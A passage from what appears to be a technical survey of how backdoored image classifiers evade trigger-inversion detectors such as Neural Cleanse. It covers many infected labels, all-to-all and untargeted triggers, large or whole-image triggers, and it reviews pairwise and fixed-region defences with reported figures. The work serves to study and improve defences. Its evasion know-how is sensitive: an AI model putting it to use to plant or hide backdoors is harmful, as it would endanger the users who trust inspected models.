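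Li and colleagues also say that the recovered triggers differ greatly from the planted ones for most of their trigger types. This is consistent with the diagnosis, because detection requires only a small mask, but it might weaken unlearning. They infer from the poor match that their attacks would survive unlearning, but they do not test this. In the released face models, where the match was also poor, unlearning reduced attack success to 3.7% and 0%. But those backdoors were fragile, and training on clean images alone reduced it to 10.91% and 0%, so neither result shows what would happen to the hidden triggers.

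The fourth type of trigger, which hides text in the image, had no such comparison. The closest test used an attack from a single source class to a single target. Neural Cleanse also missed that attack, but it violates a different assumption of the method.

Tang and colleagues show that inversion failed on TrojanNet, where the trigger recovered for an infected label was as large as one recovered for an uninfected label. They attribute this to the optimiser starting from clean images and following the gradient of the model's output, to which the backdoor contributes almost nothing until its trigger is present. Neural Cleanse should therefore miss this attack even if only one label is infected. Unlearning the recovered triggers would not help either, because they are largely unrelated to the real ones.

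*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack* reports a CIFAR-10 test with three of ten labels infected, the limit that Wang and colleagues found for digits. The highest index was 1.65, compared with 1.32 for a clean model. Masking could explain this result, but the paper also tested a variant with one infected label, which the attacker can reach only by using three triggers together. Its highest index was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 1.52 on TinyImageNet. Masking by other infected labels cannot explain those scores, which suggests that this kind of trigger is hard to invert. The comparison is imperfect because the variant also changes how the backdoor is activated.

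On TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse flagged labels 0, 2 and 7, when the infected labels were 0, 1 and 2. It therefore detected that the model had a backdoor, but missed label 1 and wrongly flagged label 7. The test flags every label whose mask norm falls below a single cutoff, so clean label 7 must have had a smaller norm than infected label 1, and no cutoff could have separated the infected labels from the clean ones. Inversion had failed to produce an unusually small mask for at least label 1.

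Two other attack papers from 2022 report low scores without enough detail to identify the cause. In the attack from *Marksman Backdoor* (2022), the attacker can choose any target label for any image, and the infected models scored below 2 on every dataset tested. The paper notes that Neural Cleanse was designed for attacks with one target. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* that Marksman's triggers vary with the image as well as the target. A single mask and pattern for all images represents such a trigger poorly, so inversion may have failed before masking had any effect.

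*M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* reports average anomaly indices below 2, the lowest among the attacks it compares. An average can stay below 2 even if some individual scores are higher, so this is weaker evidence than a count of models that passed.

### How many backdoors a model can hold

An attacker can evade detection by infecting many labels only if the network can learn that many backdoors. Wang and colleagues found that the digit, traffic-sign and PubFig models could learn a trigger for every label without losing accuracy. In the YouTube Face model, however, the average attack success rate dropped clearly once more than 15.6% of the labels, or about 200, were infected.

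The model could reliably hold far fewer triggers than the 375 infected labels that Neural Cleanse could still handle in it. To escape the test just by adding triggers, an attacker would have to plant nearly twice as many as the model could reliably hold. The attacker faced no such trade-off in the three smaller tasks.

Tang and colleagues found much lower limits for two of those tasks. They planted several triggers with the original BadNets method and measured how often the triggers worked:

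| Infected labels | Attack success, traffic signs (GTSRB) | Attack success, faces (PubFig) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 87.9% |
| 4 | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| 8 | 52.3% | 57.1% |

With eight infected labels, accuracy on clean images also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for traffic signs and 5.9 for faces. If these figures are typical, an attacker who infects enough traffic-sign labels to defeat the anomaly index ends up with triggers that work about half the time, but if the results of Wang and colleagues are more typical, masking has almost no downside for the attacker.

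The two groups followed the same basic method, so the difference probably lies in the training details. Tang and colleagues suggest that the amount of poisoned data needed to target many labels weakens the attack. The colour patterns that Wang and colleagues chose may also have been easier for the network to distinguish. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* supports the higher estimate for small tasks, with attack success above 98% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when five of the ten classes were targets.

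The number of classes matters more when the attacker can alter only a small part of the training data. Huang and colleagues gave every class its own patch as a trigger and poisoned 1% of the training images in total. The triggers succeeded 94.71% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes (the paper's text gives 84.38%), 23.6% on GTSRB, which has 43, and 0.23%, no better than guessing, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. With more classes, each backdoor gets a smaller share of the poisoned data.

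These limits depend on the attack as well as the network. Huang and colleagues' own triggers reached 85.48% on GTSRB and 22.23% on Tiny ImageNet with the same 1% of the data. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports effective backdoors for all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet-1K photo dataset after poisoning only 0.15% of the training data. TrojanNet reached all 1,000 ImageNet classes with 100% success without retraining the model. The drop in the YouTube Face model therefore does not show that classifiers with many labels are protected in general.

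Attackers are more restricted if poisoned images must keep their correct labels, so that a person checking the training data sees nothing mislabelled. Huang and colleagues tested this with 10% of the images poisoned. Separate patches succeeded only 10.84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.03% on GTSRB, while the triggers they designed themselves reached 92.22% and 39.83%. *FFCBA* (2025) argues that earlier multi-target attacks do not work under this restriction, and that single-target attacks that do work are hard to extend to more labels. It proposes an attack designed to reach every class while keeping all the labels correct.

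## One trigger that sends each class to a different label

When an attacker plants a separate trigger for each label, trigger inversion still recovers small masks, and only the scoring fails. In an all-to-all attack, the inversion step itself fails because no label has a small mask to find.

### Why inversion cannot settle on the planted trigger

A backdoored digit classifier might have a trigger that makes it label each digit $i$ as $i+1$, and 9 as 0. When Neural Cleanse tests label 3, the planted trigger sends only images of a 2 to that label. It sends the other eight digits to other labels, and a real 3 to label 4. With equal numbers of images from the nine other classes, stamping the trigger on all of them gives a success rate of 11%, but the optimiser has to reach more than 99%.

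To move the remaining eight digits to label 3, the mask has to use the ordinary features of a 3. A mask large enough to make a 0, a 5 and a 7 look like a 3 will usually work on a 2 as well, even without the planted trigger.

The same argument can be put as an inequality. Write $\delta_{i\to t}$ for the smallest change that moves images of class $i$ to label $t$. Wang and colleagues note that $\delta_{i\to t}\le|T|$ whenever a trigger $T$ sends class $i$ to $t$. But a change that works on every class must also work on the hardest one:

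$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\;\ge\;\max_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{i\to t}$$

The trigger limits all nine terms on the right in an all-to-one attack, but only one in an all-to-all attack. The other eight should stay about as large as in a clean model if the backdoor has not changed how the network separates untriggered images.

In principle, the optimiser could also reach label 3 by making every image look like a 2 and adding the planted trigger. The result would combine the mask for label 2 with the trigger. This might reduce the norm for a label that is much harder to reach than its neighbour. It can't make any label easier to reach than the easiest one already is, so it doesn't create an unusually small norm. However, a narrower spread of norms might occasionally push the label with the lowest norm over the threshold.

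To satisfy the 99% rule in a model with 10 or 43 labels, the trigger has to work on all the other classes. With 1,283 labels, it could leave up to 12 classes unaffected, assuming each class has the same number of images.

Relaxing the rule so that the optimiser has to move only 11% of the images does not solve the problem. The planted trigger would then be enough for every label, but in a clean model a small trigger could also meet that target by moving whichever class most resembles the label. And since every label in the backdoored model is infected, there would still be no uninfected labels to compare with.

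### Norms that carry no information

If this reasoning is right, the ten norms from an all-to-all model look like those from a clean one. Any rule that uses only the norms, whatever its threshold or measure of spread, would then flag both kinds of model equally often. On a test set split evenly between clean and backdoored models, a detector with detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$ has accuracy $\tfrac12(d+1-f)$, which is 50% when $d=f$.

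| | Separate trigger for every label | One all-to-all trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Change needed to bring every class to a label | No larger than that label's trigger | About as large as in a clean model |
| Recovered masks | Small | Ordinary size |
| Step that fails | Scoring | Inversion |
| Would norms from known clean models help? | Yes | No |
| Would unlearning every recovered trigger help? | Yes, if the recovered triggers match the planted ones | Probably not, since they need not contain the planted trigger |

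An early test reported in *One-pixel Signature* (2020) fits the prediction. On a test set of 100 models, Neural Cleanse had a detection success rate of around 50% for all-to-all attacks, which is what guessing would achieve if half the models were clean. ABS, a detector that stimulates individual neurons, did no better, while the paper's own detector exceeded 95%.

A larger comparison is harder to interpret. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested detectors on 160 clean and 160 backdoored models for each combination of dataset and mapping. The backdoored models covered eight attacks, some with triggers that alter the whole image or vary from image to image. These are the accuracies averaged over five datasets:

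| Detector | All-to-one | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55.0% | 23.1% |
| PT-RED (inversion) | 52.0% | 31.8% |
| TABOR (inversion with extra constraints on the trigger) | 60.2% | 45.6% |
| K-Arm (inversion) | 65.0% | 54.2% |
| UMD (scores source-target pairs jointly) | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| TRODO (no inversion) | 90.7% | 87.5% |

All four methods that invert triggers and score the results separately did worse on all-to-all attacks. The other two methods' results barely changed. TRODO, Mirzaei and colleagues' own method, measures how easily small changes make the model confident about images that belong to none of its classes, so it does not depend on where the trigger sends each class.

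But 23.1% is well below the predicted 50%. For Neural Cleanse to score that low, its false-alarm rate would have to exceed its detection rate by 54 percentage points. Xiang and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 10% to 40% for Neural Cleanse. Even with a 40% false-alarm rate, a detector that missed every backdoor would be 30% accurate. Something besides the label mapping probably contributed to the 23.1%, so the table is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

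### Several classes sharing a label

Some attacks fall between all-to-one and all-to-all, with one trigger sending groups of classes to a handful of labels. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* tested attacks on CIFAR-10 with a small white square as the trigger and 1, 2, 5, 8 or 10 target labels. With more than one target label, all six defences tested, including Neural Cleanse, worked in only a limited number of cases.

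The paper measured how often the backdoor still worked after Neural Cleanse. In one set of runs, with 0.6% of the training images poisoned, attack success after the defence averaged 30.3% with two target labels and between 68.1% and 73.8% with five, eight or ten. The two-label average had a standard deviation of 29.9 points over five runs, which the paper attributes to the defence occasionally succeeding. This is plausible because, if the trigger sends half of the classes to a label, the optimiser has fewer classes left to move with ordinary features, and the mask may be somewhat smaller. With five target labels and the paper's own choice of mapping, attack success was 85.3% without a defence and 79.4% after Neural Cleanse.

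### A few source-target pairs

An attacker can also limit the trigger to a few source classes. When each infected label has its own trigger, infecting fewer labels makes them easier to detect because there is less masking. With a single trigger, infecting fewer labels makes no difference to inversion. If the trigger sends only class 1 to label 0, then label 0 is the only infected label, but the trigger still falls far short of the 99% requirement.

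In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran Neural Cleanse on 20 CIFAR-10 models backdoored with such an attack, SSDT, and it flagged none of them. Masking cannot explain this, because each model had only one infected label. The restriction to one source class may not be the cause either, because SSDT also varies its trigger from image to image. Neural Cleanse also flagged none of 20 models with IAD, an all-to-one attack whose triggers vary in the same way, so the varying trigger could explain its failure on SSDT too.

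FeatureRE, a later inversion method that searches for the trigger in the network's internal feature space, flagged 15 of the 20 IAD models. Unicorn, another later method, searches several such spaces and flagged 11. Neither flagged any SSDT models. Since IAD triggers also vary, that variation alone does not explain the failure on SSDT. SSDT's restriction to one source class probably contributed, but SSDT also makes triggered and clean images harder to tell apart inside the network.

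### Triggers with no particular target

An untargeted trigger only has to make the model behave badly. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted targeted and untargeted triggers in agents that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which action to take. The trigger was a 3 × 3 patch in the corner of the screen. The targeted version made the agent choose one fixed action, and the untargeted version made it act at random.

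The random, untargeted backdoor was no less damaging. In the game Breakout, an agent with this backdoor lost a life after an average of 20 triggered frames, compared with 24 to 26 for agents with targeted backdoors and 723 for a normal agent shown the same patch.

When Kiourti and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the Breakout agents, it recovered a pattern close to the planted patch for the targeted attack. For the untargeted attack, it recovered a different pattern for each of the game's four actions, and none was the planted patch. They compared the patterns by eye and reported no anomaly index. They had expected the failure because Neural Cleanse relies on a trigger leading to a single label, while an untargeted trigger leads to various actions.

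If the trigger makes all four actions equally likely, the optimiser's cross-entropy loss for any one of them is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A trigger that reliably produced that action would bring the loss close to zero, so the planted patch is a poor solution for all four actions.

An all-to-all trigger always sends a given source class to the same label, such as a 2 to a 3. An untargeted trigger does not, so even a defender who searched one source class at a time would not find it.

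### Inverting a trigger for each source-target pair

Wang and colleagues anticipated attackers who restrict a trigger to some source classes, and proposed a modified search. The defender runs one optimisation for each pair of a source class and a target label, rather than one per label, using only clean images of the source class. The planted trigger then works on every image in the optimisation, so $\delta_{i\to t}\le|T|$ applies directly and the recovered mask should be small. The defender then runs the same outlier test on the norms for all the pairs.

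They tested this on MNIST with one infected pair and report that both detection and removal succeeded, but they don't give an anomaly index. This is the easiest case for the outlier test, since only one of the 90 norms belongs to an infected pair. They did not test an all-to-all attack this way.

Searching every ordered pair of source and target labels takes $K(K-1)$ optimisations for a model with $K$ labels, which is 1,806 for the traffic-sign classifier and about 1.6 million for the face model with 1,283 labels. At the 14.6 seconds per optimisation measured on the face model, the full search would take about 278 days, compared with 5.2 hours for one optimisation per label, although each run might be faster with images from only one class.

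Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra computation from a factor of $K$ to a factor of $\log K$, but they don't describe the algorithm and leave it to future work. At that rate, the 1,283-label model would take roughly two days. An obvious version would split the source classes into two groups, invert a trigger for each, and continue with the group that has the smaller mask. But a trigger that works on one class in a group of five moves only 20% of the group's images, so inversion fails on the group for the same reason as on the full set. The mask may not become clearly smaller until the group contains little besides the infected class, and the algorithm may have discarded that class by then.

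### How masking returns

A single trigger sends each class to only one label, so it can infect at most $K$ of the $K(K-1)$ pairs, a share of $1/(K-1)$. In a ten-class model, an all-to-all trigger infects 10 of the 90 pairs, or 11%. Masking from one trigger is therefore severe only when there are few classes. In the classifier with the labels stop, yield and speed limit, the all-to-all sticker infects three of the six pairs, which is enough to break the median and the MAD.

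Using several triggers raises the share of infected pairs further. If an attacker planted four all-to-all triggers in a ten-class model, each with a different mapping, 40 of the 90 pairs (44%) would be infected. An infected norm would then have to lie about nine standard deviations below the clean mean to be flagged, by the earlier formula for normally distributed norms.

Even at 11%, the pairs create a difficulty that the labels did not. Their clean norms probably vary more, because some classes resemble each other more closely than others. For example, turning a 30 km/h sign into a 50 km/h sign takes much less change than turning it into a stop sign. Under the formula, if the relative spread exceeds about 40%, even a norm of zero passes as clean.

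The number of comparisons has also grown. If each clean pair had a 2.3% chance of being falsely flagged, independently of the others, almost nine in ten clean ten-class models would have at least one false flag. To reduce that share to 5%, the defender would have to raise the threshold from 2 to about 3.25. To be flagged, an infected pair would then need a norm 3.9 standard deviations below the clean mean instead of 2.5, and the limit on the relative spread would fall from 40% to about 25%.

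The search by pairs also assumes that the trigger works on a whole source class. Kiourti and colleagues described but did not build an attack that affects only some images of a class. Against such an attack, inversion on all images of the class would again have to change the predicted label of images that the trigger does not affect.

### Methods that do not search label by label

Some newer defences avoid the loop over labels. Xu and colleagues' detector, BAN, makes small changes to the network's weights that cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In a model with an all-to-one backdoor, the misclassified images tend to receive the target label, and BAN strengthens this tendency by isolating the internal features that seem to belong to the backdoor.

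For all-to-all attacks, Xu and colleagues tested removal, not detection. BAN removes a backdoor by training the network on clean images while its weights are disturbed in this way. They applied it to WaNet, which warps the image, to IAD, and to Bpp, which reduces the image's colour detail. The table shows attack success rates for both mappings:

| Attack | Mapping | No defence | Ordinary training on clean images | FeatureRE | BAN |
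|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | All-to-one | 99.37% | 1.10% | 0.03% | 0.91% |
| WaNet | All-to-all | 91.86% | 18.03% | 91.96% | 1.11% |
| IAD | All-to-one | 97.88% | 0.46% | 0.00% | 1.48% |
| IAD | All-to-all | 90.62% | 3.72% | 91.20% | 1.13% |
| Bpp | All-to-one | 99.93% | 4.46% | 98.13% | 2.58% |
| Bpp | All-to-all | 84.68% | 1.58% | 83.87% | 1.38% |

The FeatureRE column shows fairly directly how the mapping affects inversion. FeatureRE almost eliminated WaNet and IAD when they had one target, but had no effect on either when each class had its own target. Xu and colleagues ran it only for label 0 because it was designed for all-to-one attacks. Label 0 is still one of the infected labels, and they all share the same trigger, so one might have expected a successful inversion there to weaken the attack at least a little.

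BAN reduced the average success rate of the all-to-all backdoors from 89.05% to 1.21% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Ordinary training on clean images achieved most of the reduction in success rate, bringing it down to 7.78%. Ordinary training had much less effect on an all-to-one patch trigger, which still succeeded 87.81% of the time. The all-to-all tests did not include a patch trigger, so they do not show how well BAN would remove the kind of all-to-all backdoor that Gu and colleagues introduced.

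Xu and colleagues suggest detecting an all-to-all backdoor by examining the disturbed model's predictions separately for each class. In the digit example, most errors on images of a 2 should have the predicted label 3, and most errors on images of a 3 the label 4. Xu and colleagues report no detection results for this variant.

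## Triggers made large enough to look ordinary

Masking does not occur when a model has only one infected label, because one small norm barely moves the median or the MAD. MAD scoring can still miss that label if its trigger is so large that the recovered norm is similar to those of clean labels. The trigger's size sets an upper limit on $\delta_{\forall\to t}$, but the limit is too high to make the label stand out.

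An infected label can escape detection even if its norm is below the clean range. Neural Cleanse flags a label only if its norm is more than 2 × 1.4826, or about 2.97, MADs below the median. In the invented ten-label model with one infected label, the median was 82.5 and the MAD 12.5, so the cutoff was about 45. An infected label with a norm of 50 would score 1.75, below the threshold of 2, and go unflagged, although the smallest clean norm is 60.

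For a clean label, the optimiser has to produce a pattern that the network recognises as the class itself. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a recovered trigger for CIFAR-10's "airplane" class that resembles an actual airplane and works almost perfectly, even though the class has no backdoor. A planted trigger starts to become hard to distinguish by size when its smallest working version covers nearly as much of the image as such a pattern.

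### How large a white square has to be

Wang and colleagues measured this on traffic signs. They enlarged the white square from 4 × 4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16 × 16 (25%) and left everything else in the detector unchanged. The recovered norm grew with the square. Once the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the infected label's norm lay among those of the uninfected labels and the anomaly index fell below 2. They also give limits for two other tasks:

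| Task | Labels | Largest trigger detected | Approximate number of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 18% of the image | 141 of 784 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 19% | 196 of 1,024 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 39% | 1,008 of 2,585 |

Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to clean norms growing with the number of labels. Two reasons for this growth are plausible. First, the mask has to work on images from every class, and each additional class may be harder to move to the target label than all the others. Second, the altered image has to score higher for the target label than for every other label, and a face recogniser with 1,283 people includes many similar faces.

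The three limits support this only weakly. The limit was about one percentage point higher with 43 labels than with 10, and the tasks also differ in their images and networks. A better test would vary the number of labels within one dataset.

Whether a trigger is detected depends on the spread of the clean norms as well as their size. If the clean norms are normally distributed and only one label is infected, the cutoff lies two standard deviations below their mean. When the standard deviation is 20% of the mean, an infected label goes undetected if its norm exceeds 60% of the mean. When the standard deviation is 40%, the norm only has to exceed 20% of the mean, so a fairly small trigger would be enough.

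*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also reports that enlarging the trigger evades Neural Cleanse on MNIST, as does accepting an attack success rate 10–30% lower. The second result fits the way inversion works. If the planted trigger fails on some images, the optimiser has to find other changes that flip those images to reach 99% success, and the mask grows.

Wang and colleagues point out that a white square covering a fifth of a traffic sign is easy to see, but they also say that an attacker might find ways to enlarge a trigger without making it more obvious. A trigger's visibility matters only if somebody looks at the triggered images, and a defender who inspects a model before using it has none.

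### Planted size and recovered size

Enlarging the trigger does not guarantee escape, because its size limits the recovered norm only from above. In the six infected models that Wang and colleagues first tested, the reduction ranged from 8% to 91%:

| Model | Planted norm | Recovered norm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.0 | 25% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 14.7 | 8% |
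| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.8 | 9% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171 | 70% |
| Released face model, square trigger (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311 | 91% |
| Released face model, watermark trigger (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574 | 84% |

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the reductions. The network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, so a slightly different pattern can work better than the original. The penalty on the mask also removes pixels that the backdoor does not need. They suggest a further reason for the two released models, whose attacker had tied the trigger to particular neurons. This also affected other neurons, which let a wider range of patterns activate the backdoor, and the optimiser found a small one.

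The recovered norm stays large only if every smaller change fails on more than about 1% of the clean images. The network must therefore respond only when most of the trigger is present, and must not respond to any other small pattern that the attacker never planted. The traffic-sign models seem to have met both conditions, since their recovered norms grew with the size of the square trigger. The released face models did not, and for a trigger covering 7% of the image, the recovered mask had a norm of about 1% of the image or less.

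Networks often respond to part of a trigger. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (2020), Xiang, Miller and colleagues planted nine backdoors with triggers such as a butterfly, a rainbow and a pair of sunglasses. The triggers still succeeded on 40% to 96% of images, depending on the attack, when cropped to 64% of their size, and on 21% to 73% when cropped to 36%. None reached 99%, so Neural Cleanse would have had to add to them or improve them. Its optimiser can also redesign the pattern, so these figures probably understate what a small mask can achieve.

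A large recovered norm can also mean that the optimiser failed to find a small trigger that exists. Xiang and colleagues found Neural Cleanse sensitive to the weight $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10. Unless they chose $\lambda$ carefully, they got either a small mask that did not reach the required success rate or a large one unrelated to the planted trigger.

*DF-LoGiT* (2026) reports a similar result on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Neural Cleanse scanned 100 labels, including the infected one. For every label it recovered a mask that spread over the whole image and succeeded on nearly 100% of inputs, and it flagged the wrong labels. The paper gives a single weight for the mask-size penalty, $\lambda=0.01$, whereas Wang and colleagues adjust the weight during the run, so the penalty may have been too weak to shrink the masks. The result is therefore poor evidence about large triggers,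 even though a large trigger would produce similar mask norms.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

Some attacks replace the entire picture. Harikumar, Do and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Host-free Trojan Attack*, trained traffic-sign classifiers that give the attacker's label to any picture of, say, a cat. On a 32 × 32 image, the mask for such a trigger has the largest possible norm, 1,024. Every clean label's norm has the same upper limit, because a defender can replace the whole picture with an example of that label's class. The defender therefore can't infer the infected label's norm from the size of the trigger.

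Neural Cleanse never flagged the right label in these models. It flagged a wrong label in six of ten traffic-sign models and three of ten CIFAR-10 models, and nothing in the rest. Harikumar and colleagues give no Neural Cleanse results for clean models, so these flags may be ordinary false alarms rather than signs of a backdoor. Compared with the false-alarm rates in *UMD*, only the traffic-sign figure looks unusually high.

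Other triggers are partly transparent and blended over the whole image. Qiu and colleagues say that such a trigger trivially defeats Neural Cleanse, but they did not test one. Their claim seems too strong, because the mask formula can represent a blended trigger exactly, with the same mask value at every pixel. At 10% opacity on a 32 × 32 image, the mask norm is about 102, roughly that of an opaque 10 × 10 square. A blended trigger would need about 19% opacity to match the largest white square that Neural Cleanse detected on traffic signs.

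Test results agree with the formula. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, compiled detection rates for Neural Cleanse on all-to-one attacks, taking most of the figures from an earlier paper:

| Dataset | Patch | Blended over the whole image | Colour filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 70% | 13% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| ImageNet-R (20 ImageNet classes) | 75% | 68% | 23% |
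| MNIST | 83% | 90% | 32% |

Covering the whole image is not enough for a trigger to evade Neural Cleanse, which detected blended triggers nearly as often as patches (82% versus 87% on average). False-alarm rates were 5% or lower throughout.

The average for colour filters was only 30%. A filter changes each pixel by an amount that depends on its original colour, so a single mask and pattern represent it badly. *Pick your Poison* similarly argues that triggers imitating natural reflections look minor to a person but have a large L1 norm, so the attack can go undetected even when the defender successfully reconstructs the trigger.

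In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a faint pattern added to the whole image. In one of their settings, it changes each pixel by at most 10/255, or about 4% of its range. They report that no defence they tested consistently removed the backdoor without making the model substantially less useful. That result concerns removal. The mask norm of such a trigger would not be especially large. Shifting a mid-grey pixel by 4% of its range takes a mask value of about 0.08, so a mask over the whole image would have a norm equal to about 8% of the number of pixels. Neural Cleanse detected white squares more than twice that size on traffic signs.

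Whether a faint pattern counts as large depends on the measure. Adding 4% of the range to every colour value of a 32 × 32 image produces a total change (the L1 norm of the change itself) of about 120, five times the 24 produced by a white 4 × 4 square on a mid-grey background. But the pattern is smaller than the square by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, which is about 2.2 for the pattern and 3.5 for the square.

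Xiang and colleagues describe an existing detector that uses the second measure. For each pair of a source class and a target label, it looks for an additive change with an unusually small L2 norm. They recommend running it alongside their own detector, which looks for visible objects.

### Fixing the region and measuring success

For visible triggers, Xiang and colleagues fix the size of the mask and measure the success rate, whereas Neural Cleanse requires a 99% success rate and measures the size of the mask. Their method can still detect a large trigger if part of it, or some other small pattern, redirects many images.

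The defender chooses a square region $w$ pixels wide, a source class $s$ and a target label $t$. The optimiser then looks for the pattern $v$ inside the region that makes the network most confident in $t$ on the clean images $D_s$ of the source class:

$$\max_{v}\;\sum_{x\in D_s}p_t(x'),\qquad x'=(1-M_w)\,x+M_w\,v$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to label $t$. The mask $M_w$ is 1 inside the square and 0 outside, and the optimiser cannot change it. The result is the maximum achievable misclassification fraction, the share of the source images that the best pattern sends to $t$:

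$$\rho_{stw}=\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x')=t\big]$$

Xiang and colleagues average this share over several widths and flag the model if any pair's average exceeds a threshold $\pi$. They used widths from 8% to 22% of the image's width. On a 32 × 32 image, these widths give five squares, from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7, and the largest covers under 5% of the image.

Suppose that, as the square grows, the best patterns for an infected pair redirect 50%, 80%, 95%, 100% and 100% of the images, while those for the best clean pair redirect 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70%. The averages are 85% and 36%, so a threshold of 70% separates the pairs. This comparison does not use the median or the MAD, so other infected labels cannot mask the infected pair.

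Xiang and colleagues tested nine backdoored models and a clean counterpart of each, on five datasets. They included one trigger, the rainbow, as an example of a large, irregular pattern. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, and the highest-scoring pair was always the one the attacker had chosen. That range came from the same 18 models, so the perfect separation does not give an error rate for new ones.

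Neural Cleanse flagged only two of the nine backdoored models, but this is weak evidence about the effect of trigger size because each trigger affected a single source class. That already violates the assumptions of Neural Cleanse, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge. They think the two detections occurred because those triggers also worked on other classes. They repeated three attacks with every other class as a source, and their own detector caught all three, but they report no Neural Cleanse scores for these. They also did not test the large white squares that had defeated Neural Cleanse on traffic signs.

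The method needs enough clean images. A pattern that redirects five images is much easier to find than one that redirects 200, so a clean model scores higher when the sample is small. In one CIFAR-10 test, the gap between the clean and backdoored models was clear with more than ten images per class. With fewer, the clean model's score quickly approached 100% as the square grew. Xiang and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for small samples, but a higher one seems necessary because clean models score too high.

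The position of the region can matter too. Xiang and colleagues always searched in one corner, on the grounds that a trigger placed in varying positions during training will work anywhere. They confirmed for the butterfly trigger that all four corners gave similar results. But when they trained a model with the butterfly always in the bottom-left corner, its success rate depended heavily on where they put it afterwards:

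| Position of the trigger in the test image | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Same corner as in training | 99.7% |
| One row higher | 47.8% |
| One column to the right | 14.4% |
| Random | 4.1% |

They conclude that attackers should avoid fixed positions. However, the white squares in the original Neural Cleanse experiments were always in the same corner, and an attacker who alters digital images can place the trigger exactly. To find a fixed-position backdoor, a defender might have to repeat the search across the image. The search is already long. Trying five widths for each of the 90 class pairs in a ten-class model takes 450 optimisations, and the traffic-sign classifier would need 9,030.

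The size of the region is harder to get right. A region that is too small cannot hold enough of the trigger to work, but if it is too large, the optimiser can draw the target class inside it, and clean models also score highly. Xiang and colleagues suggest setting the maximum width separately for each dataset, for example where half of the class pairs reach a modest share such as 40%. They argue that a trigger which needs a larger region would be too conspicuous to pass as an ordinary object.

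Popovic and colleagues had the same problem with their own detector, DeBackdoor, which searches for the most successful trigger within a size limit. They measured how well its scores separated clean from backdoored models, with 1.0 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 meaning chance. For patch triggers, the result was 1.0 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB but 0.9 on MNIST, where some of the planted patches were as large as 10 × 10 pixels, or 13% of the image, and could overwrite a digit. In clean models, the recovered patches clustered in the centre of the image, where the digit is. Whenever DeBackdoor chose the wrong target label, it chose 8, because other digits are easy to turn into an 8.

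A search that measures attack success also has to include the right kind of trigger. DeBackdoor used a search designed for blended triggers, and it perfectly separated clean models from models with those triggers on all four datasets. Popovic and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a new kind of attack until the defender adds a suitable template.

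## Changing the reference distribution or the threshold

Neural Cleanse estimates the normal range from every label's score, including those of infected labels. Several later detectors still compare labels with one another but leave the most suspicious scores out of the reference distribution. A defender can also keep all the scores and change the measure of spread or the threshold. Each of these repairs works only if the number of infected labels stays below some limit, and for several of them that limit is lower than the MAD's.

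### Leaving out the scores of one target label

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) describes the detector mentioned earlier that searches each class pair for a small additive trigger. The optimiser looks for a change $v_{st}$ that sends at least 80% of the clean images of source class $s$ to label $t$. The pair's score is $r_{st}=1/\lVert v_{st}\rVert_2$, so an infected pair has an unusually large score.

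They then fit a gamma distribution, a right-skewed distribution of positive numbers, to the scores that they take to be clean. If $G$ is its cumulative distribution function and $r_{\max}$ is the largest of all the scores, the test computes

$$p=1-G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

$G(r_{\max})$ is the probability that one clean score stays below $r_{\max}$. Raising it to the power $K(K-1)$ gives the probability that all $K(K-1)$ clean scores do, assuming they are independent. A small $p$ therefore means a clean model would rarely produce a score this large. The test flags the model when $p<0.05$.

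The fit leaves out the $K-1$ largest scores, because a single target label can have at most $K-1$ source classes. In a ten-class model, it uses 81 of the 90 scores. Xiang and colleagues treat these 81 as draws known to lie below the smallest omitted score, and extend the fitted curve beyond that point. Fitting a gamma distribution to the 81 scores without this condition would make it too narrow, because in a clean model the nine omitted scores are the ordinary upper tail.

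They also ran the test without leaving anything out. There were 25 CIFAR-10 models in each group:

| Models | Correct with all 90 scores in the fit | Correct with the nine largest left out |
|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel trigger, one source class | 48% | 92% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image, one source class | 44% | 92% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image, nine source classes | 52% | 100% |
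| Clean | 100% | 100% |

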